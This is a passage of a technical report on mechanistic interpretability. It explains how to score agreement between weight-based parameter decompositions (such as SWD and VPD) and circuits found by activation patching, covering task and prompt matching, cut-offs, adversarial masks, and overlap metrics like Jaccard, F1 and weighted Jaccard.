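Sparse Weight Decomposition (SWD), which Yan and colleagues published in August 2026, avoids the problem in a different way, by building weight groups that can themselves be the nodes of a circuit. It approximates a weight matrix by a product of two sparse matrices, $W \approx AB$, where inputs multiply from the left. Column $i$ of $A$ and row $i$ of $B$ form a unit. On input $h$, the unit has activation $z_i = hA_{:,i}$ and adds $z_i B_{i,:}$ to the output. Each unit is a rank-one path, like an SPD subcomponent, except that most of the entries in its column and row may be zero.

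The method finds the factors by minimising the error $\lVert hW - hAB\rVert^2$ over a small sample of activations, with a cap on the number of nonzero entries. It updates $A$ and $B$ in turn, then fixes the pattern of zeros and refits the remaining entries of $B$. As in standard circuit discovery, one then ranks the units by their attribution to a task, keeps the top $k$, and replaces the rest with their mean activations. Sufficiency is the share of the task score that remains. Necessity is the drop in score when one replaces the top $k$ instead and keeps the rest.

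Yan and colleagues first replaced a single MLP matrix in GPT-2 small and compared SWD with transcoders and VPD on four tasks. At equal language-modelling loss, SWD reached the same sufficiency and necessity with considerably fewer active edges. It needed a few thousand tokens of data, while the other methods needed about a million. The pattern held in Qwen models with up to 27 billion parameters, again with one matrix replaced. VPD with its original training objective never reached the required loss, so the circuit comparison used a variant that reconstructs the matrix's outputs.

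Replacing all 48 matrices of GPT-2 small was harder, because the errors add up. The loss was 3.90, and fine-tuning the nonzero entries reduced it to 3.44. A sparse model trained from scratch on over a hundred times as much text reached 3.45. The resulting circuits worked on all four tasks, but because of the fine-tuning, they are circuits of an adjusted network, not of the original weights.

"Edge" has a different meaning in these results. An active edge in SWD is one nonzero entry in the read or write vector of a selected unit, so it does have its own weight. A dense unit in GPT-2 small's MLP output matrix always counts as 3,840 edges, since it connects to all 3,072 inputs and 768 outputs. Some of SWD's advantage over dense subcomponents therefore comes from how edges are counted. Yan and colleagues also report fewer selected units, which is a fairer comparison. Their controls, which were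 exact but dense factorisations of the same matrix, needed more active edges than SWD, as expected from this way of counting.

Under SWD, an edge from one head to another is still a product, written as a sum of dot products between sparse write vectors and sparse read vectors. Two units interact directly only where both use the same coordinate of the stream. The pair translation is still needed, but it takes less computation. Yan and colleagues use a version of it inside one head of GPT-2 small. They screened query-key pairs by their static interaction, checked the strongest on prompts, and ablated the chosen query unit. Before the ablation, the sparse factors reproduced the head's attention with a mean KL divergence of 0.04. Removing that unit changed the pattern by 2.5, and attention shifted towards the first token.

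SWD can supply common units for scoring agreement, but a circuit selected from its factors isn't independent evidence about those factors, because the two descriptions share every approximation in $AB$. These approximations can be large. At the sparser of the paper's two main settings, the factors fitted to activations differ from the original matrix by about 41 percent of its norm, though behaviour on typical text changes much less. The factors also aren't unique, and can vary with the data sample, the starting point and the sparsity budget. Yan and colleagues cite a controlled study by Sheng and Fu (2026), in which exact claims about circuits changed with the graph, the pruning threshold and the way of representing queries and keys, while coarser summaries could stay the same. An agreement score that holds under only one translation should therefore count for less than one that holds under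 both slices and pairs.

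## Choosing the task, inputs and cut-offs

A decomposition covers everything the model does. To score it against a circuit, which covers one behaviour, researchers first have to cut the decomposition down to the weight groups that the network uses on the circuit's task.

### Matching the task on both sides

Both analyses should use the same prompts, minus any that the full model gets wrong. The prompts also have to distinguish between the rules the model might be following. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, a post that replicates work on circuit pruning in small transformers, uses prompts like "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", where the pronoun has to match the first name. The pruning prompts always paired a male name with a female one, so "match the first name" and "take the opposite of the second name" gave the same answers. When both names had the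 same gender, the full model was still right 81 percent of the time, so it must have been using the first rule. Of 100 pruning runs with different random seeds, 77 reached the required loss, but many of those produced circuits that follow the second rule, so an agreement score for a circuit pruned this way would depend on the seed.

Token positions need matching too. In VPD's graph for the prompt "< u , v >", the same key subcomponent appears at both "<" and the comma, whereas a circuit of heads and MLPs usually has one node for all positions. To match them, one can merge positions in the decomposition or split them in the circuit. Splitting keeps more information about mechanisms that move content between tokens, but it requires prompts with the same layout.

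The output measure is the easiest of these to get wrong. VPD's trained causal importances cover the model's whole output at every position, while a circuit's metric usually concerns one or two words at the end. To match the circuit's metric, Bushnaq and colleagues freeze the subcomponents and run a second optimisation that learns new causal importances for a single prompt, using a loss on one position and a penalty on the remaining importances. Only subcomponents that already had some importance on that prompt can stay. The loss can be the cross-entropy $-\log p$ of a chosen word, or the KL divergence from the full model's output at that position. Cross-entropy rewards a set of subcomponents for making the word more likely than the full model does, whereas KL divergence penalises this, so KL divergence is the better choice if the aim is to describe the model.

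Ablation settings also belong on the list. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) reports that a circuit's faithfulness is lower when ablated activations are replaced with activations from other prompts than when they are replaced with mean activations. Faithfulness also depends on whether nodes or edges are ablated, and rises with the number of prompts used to compute the mean.

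### Selecting the groups

Causal importance is the obvious criterion for selecting groups, since it tracks whether the output needs a subcomponent. Local activation is cheaper. Bushnaq and colleagues define it as

$$a_c = \lVert u_c\rVert\, v_c^\top x,$$

which measures how strongly the input drives the subcomponent, even if later layers suppress the effect. One of VPD's subcomponents responds mainly to verbs. In "I'd like to do something like this", it has activations of 12.7 and 19.1 on "do" and the first "like", with causal importance 1 on both. On the second "like", which is not a verb, its activation is 2.9 and its causal importance is 0. A rule that keeps every nonzero activation would keep it there as well, and a network that packs many features into few dimensions produces a lot of small activations like this one.

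Selection by curvature asks how much the output changes when a weight group shrinks slightly. Suppose the task has two possible answers, the model gives the correct one probability $p$, and $d$ is the difference between their logits (the scores that become probabilities). If $m_c$ is the factor that multiplies subcomponent $c$, then reducing it from 1 to $1-\epsilon$ changes the output by a KL divergence of about

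$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\epsilon^2\, p(1-p)\left(\frac{\partial d}{\partial m_c}\right)^2 .$$

On a single prompt, curvature ranks subcomponents by the size of their gradient attribution, so if the circuit comes from edge attribution patching, some of the agreement arises because both methods use gradients. Across prompts, the factor $p(1-p)$ gives more weight to those on which the model is unsure. It is 0.25 at $p = 0.5$ but about 0.01 at $p = 0.99$, so a mechanism that makes the model confident can have almost no curvature. Curvature is still useful for L3D's directions if they all have the same length, because one can perturb these directions but not remove them.

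### Setting cut-offs

The exact cut-off for causal importance may matter less than expected. When Bushnaq and colleagues kept only subcomponents with an importance above 0, the model's loss on ordinary text was 2.94, against 2.71 for the full model. Raising the cut-off to 0.1 gave 2.95, and raising it to 0.5 gave 3.02. The 0.1 cut-off also made the remaining activations much more coherent, as judged by a language model that had to spot the odd text out. These results make 0.1 a sensible default without reference to any circuit. But they are averages over general text, so the measurement is worth repeating on the task's own prompts.

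The equivalent for circuits is to fix a level of faithfulness and take the smallest circuit that reaches it. Researchers should make both choices before looking at the overlap. Twenty cut-offs on each side give 400 possible scores, and the best of them will look good partly by luck. Anyone who wants to tune the cut-offs can do so on half of the prompts and report the score on the other half.

The alternative is to sweep the cut-offs and publish all the scores. A sweep shows whether the decomposition and the circuit give different rankings of the network's parts, or similar rankings that are cut off at different points.

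### What paired prompts cancel

A circuit might be found by patching between the prompts "The princess lost" and "The prince lost", with the difference between the logits of "her" and "his" as the metric. The weights that recognise "lost" as a verb and make a possessive pronoun more likely do much the same thing in both runs. Patching only detects differences between the runs, so the circuit omits these weights, while the decomposition keeps them because the model predicts "her" less well without them.

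*Optimal ablation for interpretability* classifies this kind of patching as partial ablation, since the replacement activation still depends on the input and can carry information about it. Groups that are active on almost every token are the extreme case, because they look like errors in nearly any comparison with a patched circuit.

Using VPD, Bushnaq and colleagues found 150 subcomponents for "her" on the princess prompt and 160 for "his" on the prince prompt. Of these, 95 appear in both sets at the same positions, including those that detect the verb. If a patched circuit matched the other 55 princess subcomponents perfectly, the 95 shared ones (63 percent of the decomposition's set) would still count as false positives, even though neither method had made a mistake.

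The remedy is to select groups whose importance differs between the paired prompts $x$ and $x'$:

$$\lvert g_c(x) - g_c(x')\rvert > t .$$

For this pair, that leaves 55 subcomponents on one side and 65 on the other. Some of these may be due more to the settings than to the prompts, since the two runs used different sparsity penalties (0.09 for the princess prompt and 0.05 for the prince prompt). A proper comparison would use the same penalty for both runs.

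Selecting subcomponents by how much their importance differs between the prompts also drops some that matter. The information that the princess is female reaches the word "lost" through the last attention layer, and this depends on a key subcomponent that is important on almost every token. Its importance hardly changes between the prompts, so the rule drops it. The rule would also miss a subcomponent that is important on both prompts but behaves differently on each. For example, the replication post describes a node that is positive when the first name is female and negative when it is male. A subcomponent like that could have causal importance 1 on both prompts while carrying the signal that the circuit describes.

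Selecting by the difference in activation, weighted by its effect on the metric, would catch that second kind:

$$\big(v_c^\top (x'_c - x_c)\big)\,\big(u_c^\top \nabla L\big),$$

where $x_c$ and $x'_c$ are the inputs to the subcomponent's matrix on the two prompts and $\nabla L$ is the gradient at its output. But this is edge attribution patching applied to subcomponents, so agreement with a circuit found the same way proves less. It also needs paired prompts. *Optimal ablation* points out that someone has to design these by hand for each task, and that for some tasks a suitable pair may not exist.

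One can instead change the circuit side so that it keeps the shared machinery. Replacing activations with their mean over general text works better for this than using their mean over the task's own prompts. The task mean won't keep the shared machinery, because if every prompt contains "lost", the mean still contains the signal for a verb. *Optimal ablation* has the same limitation, because it replaces each activation with the constant that gives the lowest loss on the task.

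Replacing activations with zeros removes the shared signal completely, but it also does other damage. For the median head or MLP in GPT-2 small on the "Mary and John" task, the best constant caused only 11 percent as much loss as zero. *Optimal ablation* attributes the excess to "spoofing", where the replacement value gives later layers misleading information instead of only removing information. Its ranking of components by zero ablation correlated at only 0.59 with the ranking from paired prompts, compared with 0.83 for means and 0.91 for optimal constants. Switching to zeros would therefore change the circuit for reasons unrelated to shared machinery. It seems best to report two scores, one comparing the full task set with a circuit found using general-text means, and one comparing the difference set with a patched circuit.

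### Six subcomponents or 150

Bushnaq and colleagues used the second optimisation described above to find their sets of six and 150 subcomponents for "The princess lost her crown", with cross-entropy on "her" as the loss. In one run they used plain masks, which multiply each subcomponent by its causal importance. In the other, half of the loss came from random masks and half from adversarial masks, which they optimised with four steps of gradient ascent to be as harmful as possible. They then tested both sets with all three kinds of mask. For comparison, the full model gives "her" a probability of 0.586.

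| How the set was pruned | Subcomponents | "her", plain masks | "her", random masks | "her", adversarial masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain masks | 6 | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |
| Random and adversarial masks | 150 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |

The six subcomponents also predict "her" in "The lady lost her crown", again with a probability of 0.895, though this falls to 0.275 with random masks. Deleting just one of them from the full model, an output subcomponent in the last attention layer, changes the top prediction to "his", so the six are not an accident. Bushnaq and colleagues attribute the adversarial failure to the six raising the probability of "her" without suppressing pathways that predict other words. Pruning with random masks alone did not fix this. It left 14 subcomponents, which also gave "her" a probability below 0.0005 against the adversary.

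All six also appear among the 150, at the same positions. Their Jaccard overlap, which is the number of shared items divided by the number of items in either set, is

$$\frac{6}{150} = 0.04 .$$

This score makes the two analyses look almost unrelated, even though one set contains the other. The overlap between the prince and princess sets is eleven times as high, at $95/215 = 0.44$, although they describe different prompts with different answers. The six subcomponents are also nearly the same as the most strongly attributed ones in the two main pathways of the 150. So the two analyses identify broadly the same subcomponents as most important, but use different cut-offs.

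The masks may not explain the whole gap. The run that found six used a sparsity penalty of 1.0, while the run that found 150 used 0.09, and the higher penalty would by itself favour a smaller set. A run with plain masks and a penalty of 0.09 would separate the two effects. When tested with plain masks, both sets also give "her" a higher probability than the model's own 0.586, as expected from a loss that rewards raising that probability.

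### How strong should the adversary be?

Bushnaq and colleagues think the same fault affects any work that selects nodes by masking without an adversary, which is a large share of research on subgraphs. A commenter from their team explained under the replication post that, in a big enough graph, a search can delete important nodes whose effects cancel and then get almost any desired output from the few that remain.

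A post replicating *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) gives good evidence that a circuit search can assemble a mechanism from unrelated parts of a model. The paper pruned transformers whose weights are mostly zero and found circuits about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models. The post's author ran the same kind of search on a nonsense task, where the right continuation of a sentence such as "when rita went to the woods," is "when" if the name is female and "is" if it is male. About 30 nodes were enough for over 95 percent accuracy, compared with about 10 for the real pronoun task. The model had no reason to learn the nonsense rule, so the search must have put those nodes together from parts that serve other purposes.

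This evidence is limited because the post mostly ablated to zero, while the original work used means. The post's author thinks means might have given more faithful circuits of around 100 nodes. The original work also checked that deleting a circuit's nodes from the full model ruined performance, but that check can't rule out the fault, because a small set can be necessary without being complete. For example, VPD's output subcomponent for "her" is necessary in that sense, but the set of six that contains it still fails.

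The claim is weaker for circuits found by patching one edge at a time, because this method doesn't search for combinations that happen to cancel. The post's author expects attribution graphs to be more faithful for a similar reason. But the usual test of such a circuit ablates everything outside it at once, which tests only one of very many possible combinations.

The main objection to adversarial masks is that they may exploit interference noise. A network that holds more circuits than it has neurons gets a small, random contribution from each inactive circuit, and these mostly cancel. An adversary can keep the positive contributions and delete the negative ones. With $n$ contributions of size $\epsilon$, the random sum is about $\epsilon\sqrt{n}$, while the adversary can reach about $\epsilon n/2$. For $n = 10{,}000$, the adversary's sum is 50 times larger. The extra subcomponents in the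 set of 150 might therefore be needed only to withstand an attack that never happens in normal use.

Noise of this kind exists in real models. A note in the Transformer Circuits Thread uses the effect on training loss to show that a weight in a trained transformer is interference. Removing the least effective 70 percent of the virtual weights it studied raised the loss by only 0.01 nats (the unit of loss when using natural logarithms).

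Bushnaq and colleagues accept the objection and limit their adversary. When they evaluate a whole decomposition, the adversary has to use the same masks for every text in a batch, so it can't tune them to the noise in one text. This is impossible with a single prompt, so there they let the adversary control only the subcomponents that already had some causal importance on the prompt, and draw the other masks at random. At an average of 205 such subcomponents per position, it would control roughly 600 on the three words "The princess lost". By the same arithmetic, it could still multiply the noise about twelvefold, so noise may account for some of the 150.

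It can't easily account for the result on the bracket prompt "< u , v >", where plain masks left 14 subcomponents and adversarial pruning left 158. The full model gives ">" a probability of 0.547 after "v". Deleting the third attention layer's output subcomponents at that position, without an adversary, lowers this to 0.02. Other closing brackets become more likely, with ")" rising from 0.079 to 0.279, so the deleted weights evidently carried information about which bracket to close. Deleting the previous attention layer's output subcomponents from the full model lowers the probability of ">" to 0.015. Deleting the same subcomponents from the set of 158 gives 0.021 with adversarial masks but leaves the probability at about 1.000 with plain masks. Here the adversarial test agrees with ordinary deletion from the full model, while the plain test doesn't detect the damage.

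Although plain masks leave out weights that matter, adversarial masks keep some that matter very little. In the last attention layer, deleting all but one of the output subcomponents that the adversarial search had kept lowers ">" only from 0.547 to 0.498.

It is not obvious how strong to make the adversary. The KL divergence between VPD's decomposition and the original model is 0.83 after 20 steps of adversarial search, 1.35 after 40, 3.84 after 80 and 25.3 after 160. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest requiring robustness only to ablations that someone might realistically perform. For an agreement score, this means at least using the same adversary on both sides, masking subcomponents in the decomposition and edges in the circuit, and making it use one set of masks for many prompts of the same task. It also makes sense to repeat the comparison with plain masks, random masks and adversaries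 of a few different strengths. If the selected sets grow sharply when the adversary is introduced and then level off, the plain-mask sets were probably incomplete. If they keep growing with every extra search step, noise is the more likely explanation for the growth.

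## Overlap scores and partial credit

Suppose a circuit translates into 6 units, a decomposition selects 8 units for the same task, and 4 units appear on both lists. A unit can be a head's slice of a matrix, an edge, or a pair of subcomponents, as long as both sides use the same kind. There are at least five ways to turn these counts into a score, and in this example they give results from 0.40 to 0.67.

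### Five scores from three numbers

Write $C$ for the circuit's units and $D$ for the decomposition's.

| Score | Formula | Question it answers | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | $\lvert C\cap D\rvert / \lvert D\rvert$ | How much of the decomposition's selection is in the circuit? | 0.50 |
| Recall | $\lvert C\cap D\rvert / \lvert C\rvert$ | How much of the circuit did the decomposition select? | 0.67 |
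| F1 | $2\lvert C\cap D\rvert / (\lvert C\rvert+\lvert D\rvert)$ | How large is the shared part next to an average list? | 0.57 |
| Jaccard | $\lvert C\cap D\rvert / \lvert C\cup D\rvert$ | Of all units on either list, how many are on both? | 0.40 |
| Overlap coefficient | $\lvert C\cap D\rvert / \min(\lvert C\rvert,\lvert D\rvert)$ | How much of the shorter list lies inside the longer one? | 0.67 |

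Precision and recall come from information retrieval, where one of the two lists is the correct answer, but neither the decomposition nor the circuit is known to be correct. A precision of 0.50 means that the circuit lacks half of the decomposition's units. The circuit could be wrong to omit them, for example because comparing paired prompts cancelled out mechanisms that both prompts use. Using the decomposition as the reference instead of the circuit would swap the values of precision and recall.

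The other three scores follow from these two. F1 is their harmonic mean and the overlap coefficient is whichever is larger. Jaccard is a function of F1,

$$J = \frac{F_1}{2-F_1},$$

so the two always put pairs of lists in the same order, and reporting both adds nothing. F1 is the higher number except at 0 and 1, which matters when comparing results across papers. Circuit papers mostly report Jaccard, under the name intersection over union. *The Validation Gap* (2025), on how language models check arithmetic, also gives the overlap coefficient, which it calls intersection over minimum, and computes both separately at each token position.

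A symmetric score doesn't show which list contains the other. Hanna and colleagues compared a circuit for naming a capital's country with one for naming a category (after "diamonds, and other", the answer is "gems"). The Jaccard overlap of their nodes was 0.58. The category circuit reached a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capitals task, but the capitals circuit reached only 0.2 on the category task. Because the category circuit was much larger, precision and recall would have differed, which would at least have been a sign of the asymmetry.

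### What set size does

A Jaccard score can't exceed the size of the smaller list divided by the size of the larger. In the worked example the maximum is 6/8, or 0.75, reached when all six circuit units are among the eight. Real circuits can differ in size by much more. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) reports that, on average, its circuit for subject–verb agreement contained 0.71 percent of a model's edges and its circuit for a task about coloured objects contained 3.00 percent. If the first lay entirely inside the second, their Jaccard score would be 0.24. The "princess" sets of six and 150 have a Jaccard score of 0.04 but an overlap coefficient of 1.

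To see how a cut-off affects the scores, suppose the decomposition ranks its units by importance and the six circuit units are ranked 1, 2, 4, 7, 12 and 20. Selecting the top 8 units reproduces the worked example.

| Units selected | Shared | Precision | Recall | F1 | Jaccard | Overlap coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.75 |
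| 8 | 4 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| 20 | 6 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.30 | 1.00 |

The overlap coefficient is 1 in the first and last rows of the table, and it would still be 1 if the decomposition selected the whole network. It measures how much of the smaller list is contained in the larger one, so it needs to be reported with the sizes of both lists.

One remedy is to force both lists to the same length. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026), which tests circuit discovery against published circuits, matches circuit size within every pair it compares. When the sizes are equal, precision, recall, F1 and the overlap coefficient are all the same number. However, the comparison then ignores how many units are necessary according to each method, which was the main disagreement between the sets of six and 150.

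Average precision avoids picking a cut-off on the decomposition's side. Go down the ranking, note the precision each time a circuit unit turns up, and take the mean:

$$AP = \frac{1}{\lvert C\rvert}\sum_{j=1}^{\lvert C\rvert}\frac{j}{r_j},$$

where $r_j$ is the rank of the $j$-th circuit unit to appear. For the ranks above this gives 0.67. If the first four circuit units had come at ranks 5, 6, 7 and 8, every score at a cut-off of 8 would be unchanged, but average precision would drop to 0.36, because four wrong units now lead the list.

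Average precision is the better choice when the units have graded scores and the cut-off was chosen for convenience. It makes less sense when an optimisation selects the set as a whole, as in adversarial pruning, because the units may work only in combination and their order means little.

Ties are a problem for any ranking, and causal importance produces many of them because many subcomponents can have values of exactly 0 or 1. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) compared an ordinary transformer with one in which 75 percent of the weights were zero, listing the ten attention heads with the most routing connections in each. Breaking ties by enumeration order gave the two lists a Jaccard overlap of 0.666, but breaking them at random gave only 0.028. Most of the apparent agreement had come from numbering the heads the same way in both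 models. When ranking subcomponents by causal importance, it is safer to average the overlap score over many random orderings of the ties, or to break them with a second measure such as the effect of ablation.

If the circuit side also has scores, one can compare the two rankings directly. To compare two gradient methods with real patching, Hanna and colleagues took the top $n$ edges from each ranking and divided the number in common by $n$, for every $n$ up to 400. Over all edges, plain edge attribution patching gave a ranking closer to that of real patching than the version that averages gradients over several points, but a correlation over the full ranking mostly measures the order of edges that don't matter. Among roughly the top 50 edges, the averaged version generally overlapped more with real patching, and it also found more faithful circuits on many tasks.

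### What counts as one unit

In GPT-2 small, one MLP matrix holds 768 × 3,072 weights, about 2.36 million. One head's slice of a query matrix holds 768 × 64, or 49,152. The MLP matrix is 48 times as large, yet each counts as one unit on a list of matrices and slices.

Suppose that nine of the ten units in the worked example are head slices and the tenth is an MLP matrix. If that matrix is one of the four shared units, counting parameters gives a Jaccard score of 51/57, or 0.89. If it is one of the four that only the decomposition selected, the score is 4/57, or 0.07. Counting units gives 0.40 in both cases.

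Comparing nodes instead of edges can change the score just as much. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) compares pairs of circuits for the same task. On the "Mary and John" task, the two circuits had a Jaccard score of 0.64 for nodes and 0.04 for edges. The node score is not far above chance, because the circuits contained 68 and 73 percent of all nodes, and two random sets of those sizes would score about 0.54. Like head slices, a list of nodes also omits the connections between them.

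At the other extreme, Sheng and Fu compared individual weights between their dense and sparse models. They found zero overlap, the same as for a random sample. The rankings still contained information, since ablating the highest-ranked weights raised the loss more than ablating matched random ones in 16 of 18 cases. Two informative rankings can therefore have nothing in common when the units are this small, although two descriptions of one network should overlap more than two separately trained networks.

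Counting units is the simplest option and suits lists whose units are all of one kind, but the score depends on how finely a method splits its units. If the decomposition had split one of its unmatched units in two, the Jaccard score would have dropped from 0.40 to 0.36 with no change in the weights.

Counting parameters removes that problem for slices and matrices, but it gives larger matrices more weight just because of their size. For subcomponents, it isn't clear what to count. A rank-one piece of an MLP matrix in GPT-2 small can affect all 2.36 million entries, but 3,840 numbers are enough to specify the piece.

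Weighting by causal effect comes closest to what the comparison is about. Let $a_i$ be the weight the circuit gives to unit $i$ and $b_i$ the weight the decomposition gives it, each at least zero and each list scaled to sum to 1. Weighted Jaccard is

$$J_w = \frac{\sum_i \min(a_i,b_i)}{\sum_i \max(a_i,b_i)}.$$

$J_w$ is ordinary Jaccard if the weights are unscaled and are all 0 or 1. Suppose the circuit gives weights of 0.40, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.10 to the four units it shares with the decomposition, and 0.03 and 0.02 to the two that the decomposition missed. The decomposition gives the shared units 0.35, 0.25, 0.20 and 0.10, and divides the remaining 0.10 among its four extra units. The minima sum to 0.85 and the maxima to 1.15, so $J_w = 0.74$. The two descriptions agree about the units with the most weight, which the plain score of 0.40 does not reflect.

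Hanna and colleagues suggest comparing circuits in a similar way, using a graph edit distance weighted by each edge's score. They point out that this would require published circuits to include those scores.

Weighted Jaccard has some traps of its own:

- Some heads lower the metric, so their effects are negative. Taking absolute values lets a unit that helps in one description match a unit that hurts in the other. Giving every unit two entries, one for positive and one for negative effect, prevents this.
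- Causal importance can't serve as $b_i$ without further work, because a value of 1 doesn't show how much would change without the subcomponent.
- If one ablation experiment supplies the weights for both sides, the weights of shared units agree by construction. The score then only measures whether the important units are on both lists, which is still useful but is a weaker result.
- Units with a backup, which single ablations can miss, get too little weight.

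For these reasons it seems wise to publish the plain counts alongside the weighted score. Parameter counts add little for subcomponents.

### Partial credit for near misses

All of these scores treat a unit as either matched or unmatched. Suppose that one of the two circuit units the decomposition missed is the edge from head 3.0 to the value input of head 7.9 in GPT-2 small. Suppose also that the decomposition did select a subcomponent in head 3.0's output and one in head 7.9's value matrix, but that the direction the first writes is almost perpendicular to the direction the second reads, so there is practically no direct link between them. Instead, the decomposition's graph has a path from head 3.0 through MLP 5 to head 7.9. A strict score gives no credit for this indirect path, which seems harsh.

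Credit by level is 0.25 if only the layer matches, 0.5 if the matrix also matches, 0.75 if the head within that matrix matches too, and 1 if the direction matches as well. In the example, both ends match down to the head but not in direction, so the credit is 0.75.

Another scheme gives a fixed credit, say 0.5, when both of an edge's nodes are present but the edge is missing. This suits cases where the methods agree on which components take part but disagree on how they are connected.

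A third form of partial credit is for an equivalent path, and the amount should depend on an experiment. One can patch the edge that the circuit names, then patch the path that the decomposition names, and divide the smaller effect on the metric by the larger. If patching the edge lowers the metric by 1.0 and patching the path lowers it by 0.6, the credit is 0.6. The ratio compares only the sizes of the effects, so it helps to check that both interventions also affect the metric on the same prompts.

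| Scheme | Credit for the near miss | Recall in the worked example |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 0 | 0.67 |
| Both end nodes present | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Equivalent path | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| By level | 0.75 | 0.79 |

The table gives only recall, because precision needs a rule for many-to-one matches like the path, in which two of the decomposition's edges replace one of the circuit's.

There is good reason to allow for equivalent paths. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that in some larger models the same components recurred across splits of the data while the top edges varied. It attributes this to several equivalent sub-pathways.

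Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. They extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five language models, varying only how common the prompt tokens were in the training data. The circuits differed in structure, and those for rare tokens were larger. Yet edges found with tokens from one frequency range generally worked on the others, and in every model but the smallest, the core shared by most ranges recovered at least 99 percent of circuit performance. Strict edge matching would have counted many of these differences as disagreement about the mechanism. The main result covers a simple task and models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, though a smaller test on subject–verb agreement was consistent with it.

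### How generous schemes can be gamed

A scheme that gives partial credit for near misses also gives credit to selections that contain no information about the task. With credit by level, one could pick an arbitrary subcomponent for each head in each of the query, key, value and output matrices, or 576 subcomponents in GPT-2 small, and every edge between two heads would earn 0.75 whatever the task. This is even easier with subcomponents that span several heads, like those in the VPD model, because a rule that accepts any nonzero norm in the right head would give head-level credit to almost all of them. Multiplying the credit by the share of the subcomponent that lies in that head fixes most of this problem.

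Crediting end nodes is worse because edges far outnumber nodes. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges but only 158 nodes, counting the input and output, and a selection that includes every node earns at least half credit on every edge. Bayat Makou and colleagues measured how a similar leniency affects circuit accuracy by testing each circuit with only its selected edges, and again with every outgoing edge from those edges' source nodes. Including the extra edges raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. Accuracy measures behaviour rather than overlap, but the increase shows how much a few correct nodes can raise a circuit's score.

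Paths are the easiest to find by accident. There are 36 heads and four MLPs between head 3.0 and head 7.9, and a two-step path could run through any of these 40 nodes. Longer paths are far more numerous. In a decomposition with a dense graph, some path will nearly always exist, so a path should get credit only after an intervention has shown that it carries the signal.

Precision gives some protection against rewarding large selections, since a selection of 576 subcomponents for a small circuit will include many that match nothing, but only if unmatched units still lower the score. Researchers can also score the same selection against the circuit for an unrelated task. If partial credit raises both scores by the same amount, it has rewarded size or location, and the increase shouldn't count as agreement. In any case, researchers should report the strict score alongside the one with partial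 credit. If the two are far apart, the result depends on the credit values, which researchers should fix in advance, like the cut-offs.

### Two uses in practice

*Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024) contains an early overlap result for a model much larger than GPT-2. It compares two circuits in CodeLlama-13B, a code model with about 3.9 million edges in its graph. Both circuits evaluate Boolean expressions such as "(not False) and True", one when the prompt gives an instruction and the other when it gives three solved examples. The instruction circuit has 1,041 edges, the examples circuit has 1,464, and they share 653.

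The paper reports the overlap as 62.7 percent of the sparser circuit's edges (the overlap coefficient). The same counts give 44.6 percent of the larger circuit's edges and a Jaccard score of 0.35, where the maximum for lists of these sizes is 0.71. All three figures are correct, but each could give a quite different impression if reported alone. Chance does not explain the overlap, since two random sets of these sizes would share less than one edge on average.

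The paper also ran the 653 shared edges as a separate circuit. With the instruction prompt, this circuit reached 72.5 percent accuracy, compared with 79.25 percent for the full instruction circuit. With solved examples, it reached 68.25 percent, compared with 87.25 percent for the circuit found on those prompts. The shared edges therefore account for most of the behaviour with the instruction prompt and noticeably less of it with solved examples, a difference that no overlap score could have shown. Both full circuits also came from the same method, so their overlap is weak evidence of how high a score to expect between a circuit and a decomposition.

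Mechanistic Validity, a website that sets out criteria for judging claims about circuits, proposes a comparison closer to this report's subject in *B09 — Weight Classifier*. The procedure computes features of each attention head from the weights alone, such as norms and effective rank, and trains a classifier on them to predict which heads belong to a task's circuit. Agreement is the Jaccard score between the predicted circuit and the one from edge attribution patching. A score above 0.7 counts as strong agreement, and one below 0.3 means that the methods capture different structure.

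The source calls for some caution because the project's home page names neither an author nor an underlying paper. Its table of references also lists one preprint twice under different authors and credits edge attribution patching to Lieberum and colleagues, whereas Hanna and colleagues credit it to Nanda. The procedure is also flawed because the classifier is trained on circuits found by activation-based methods, so its agreement with an activation-based circuit partly reflects that training unless the test uses tasks it has never seen. The classifier is also not a parameter decomposition, since it labels whole heads without decomposing the weights.

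The fixed bands fail for more general reasons. The agreement circuit from earlier would score below 0.3 even though it is fully nested inside the coloured-objects circuit. The pair from *All Circuits Lead to Rome* would be near the top of the middle band when scored by nodes, but well inside the lowest band when scored by edges.

Circuits for different tasks can also have high overlap scores. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), circuits for any two tasks in the Gemma-2 models had component-level scores of 0.62 to 1.00 under one attribution method, and the circuits for Boolean logic and for the "Mary and John" task were identical. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compared circuits for variants of the same task and found average edge scores between 0.30 and 0.66, a range the bands do not classify.

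Mechanistic Validity doesn't keep to its own thresholds either. Its *D — How to Choose an Instrument* sets the threshold for strong convergence at 0.5. Its *Design Principles* reports a score of about zero between the two methods in its own work, and recommends treating such a disagreement as a result to explain.

A relative test on the same site is more reliable. Mechanistic Validity's *measurement theory* calls for scoring every combination of several methods and several circuits. Agreement should be highest between two methods on the same task, such as "Mary and John", lower between one method's results on two different tasks, and lowest between different methods on different tasks. If one method's circuits for different tasks resemble each other more than two methods' circuits for the same task do, the scores mostly reflect the method. The test needs no fixed threshold, though differences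 in list size can still change the order. Applying it to a decomposition and a set of circuits requires at least two tasks and the same translation and counting unit throughout.

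## Comparing weight directions and subspaces

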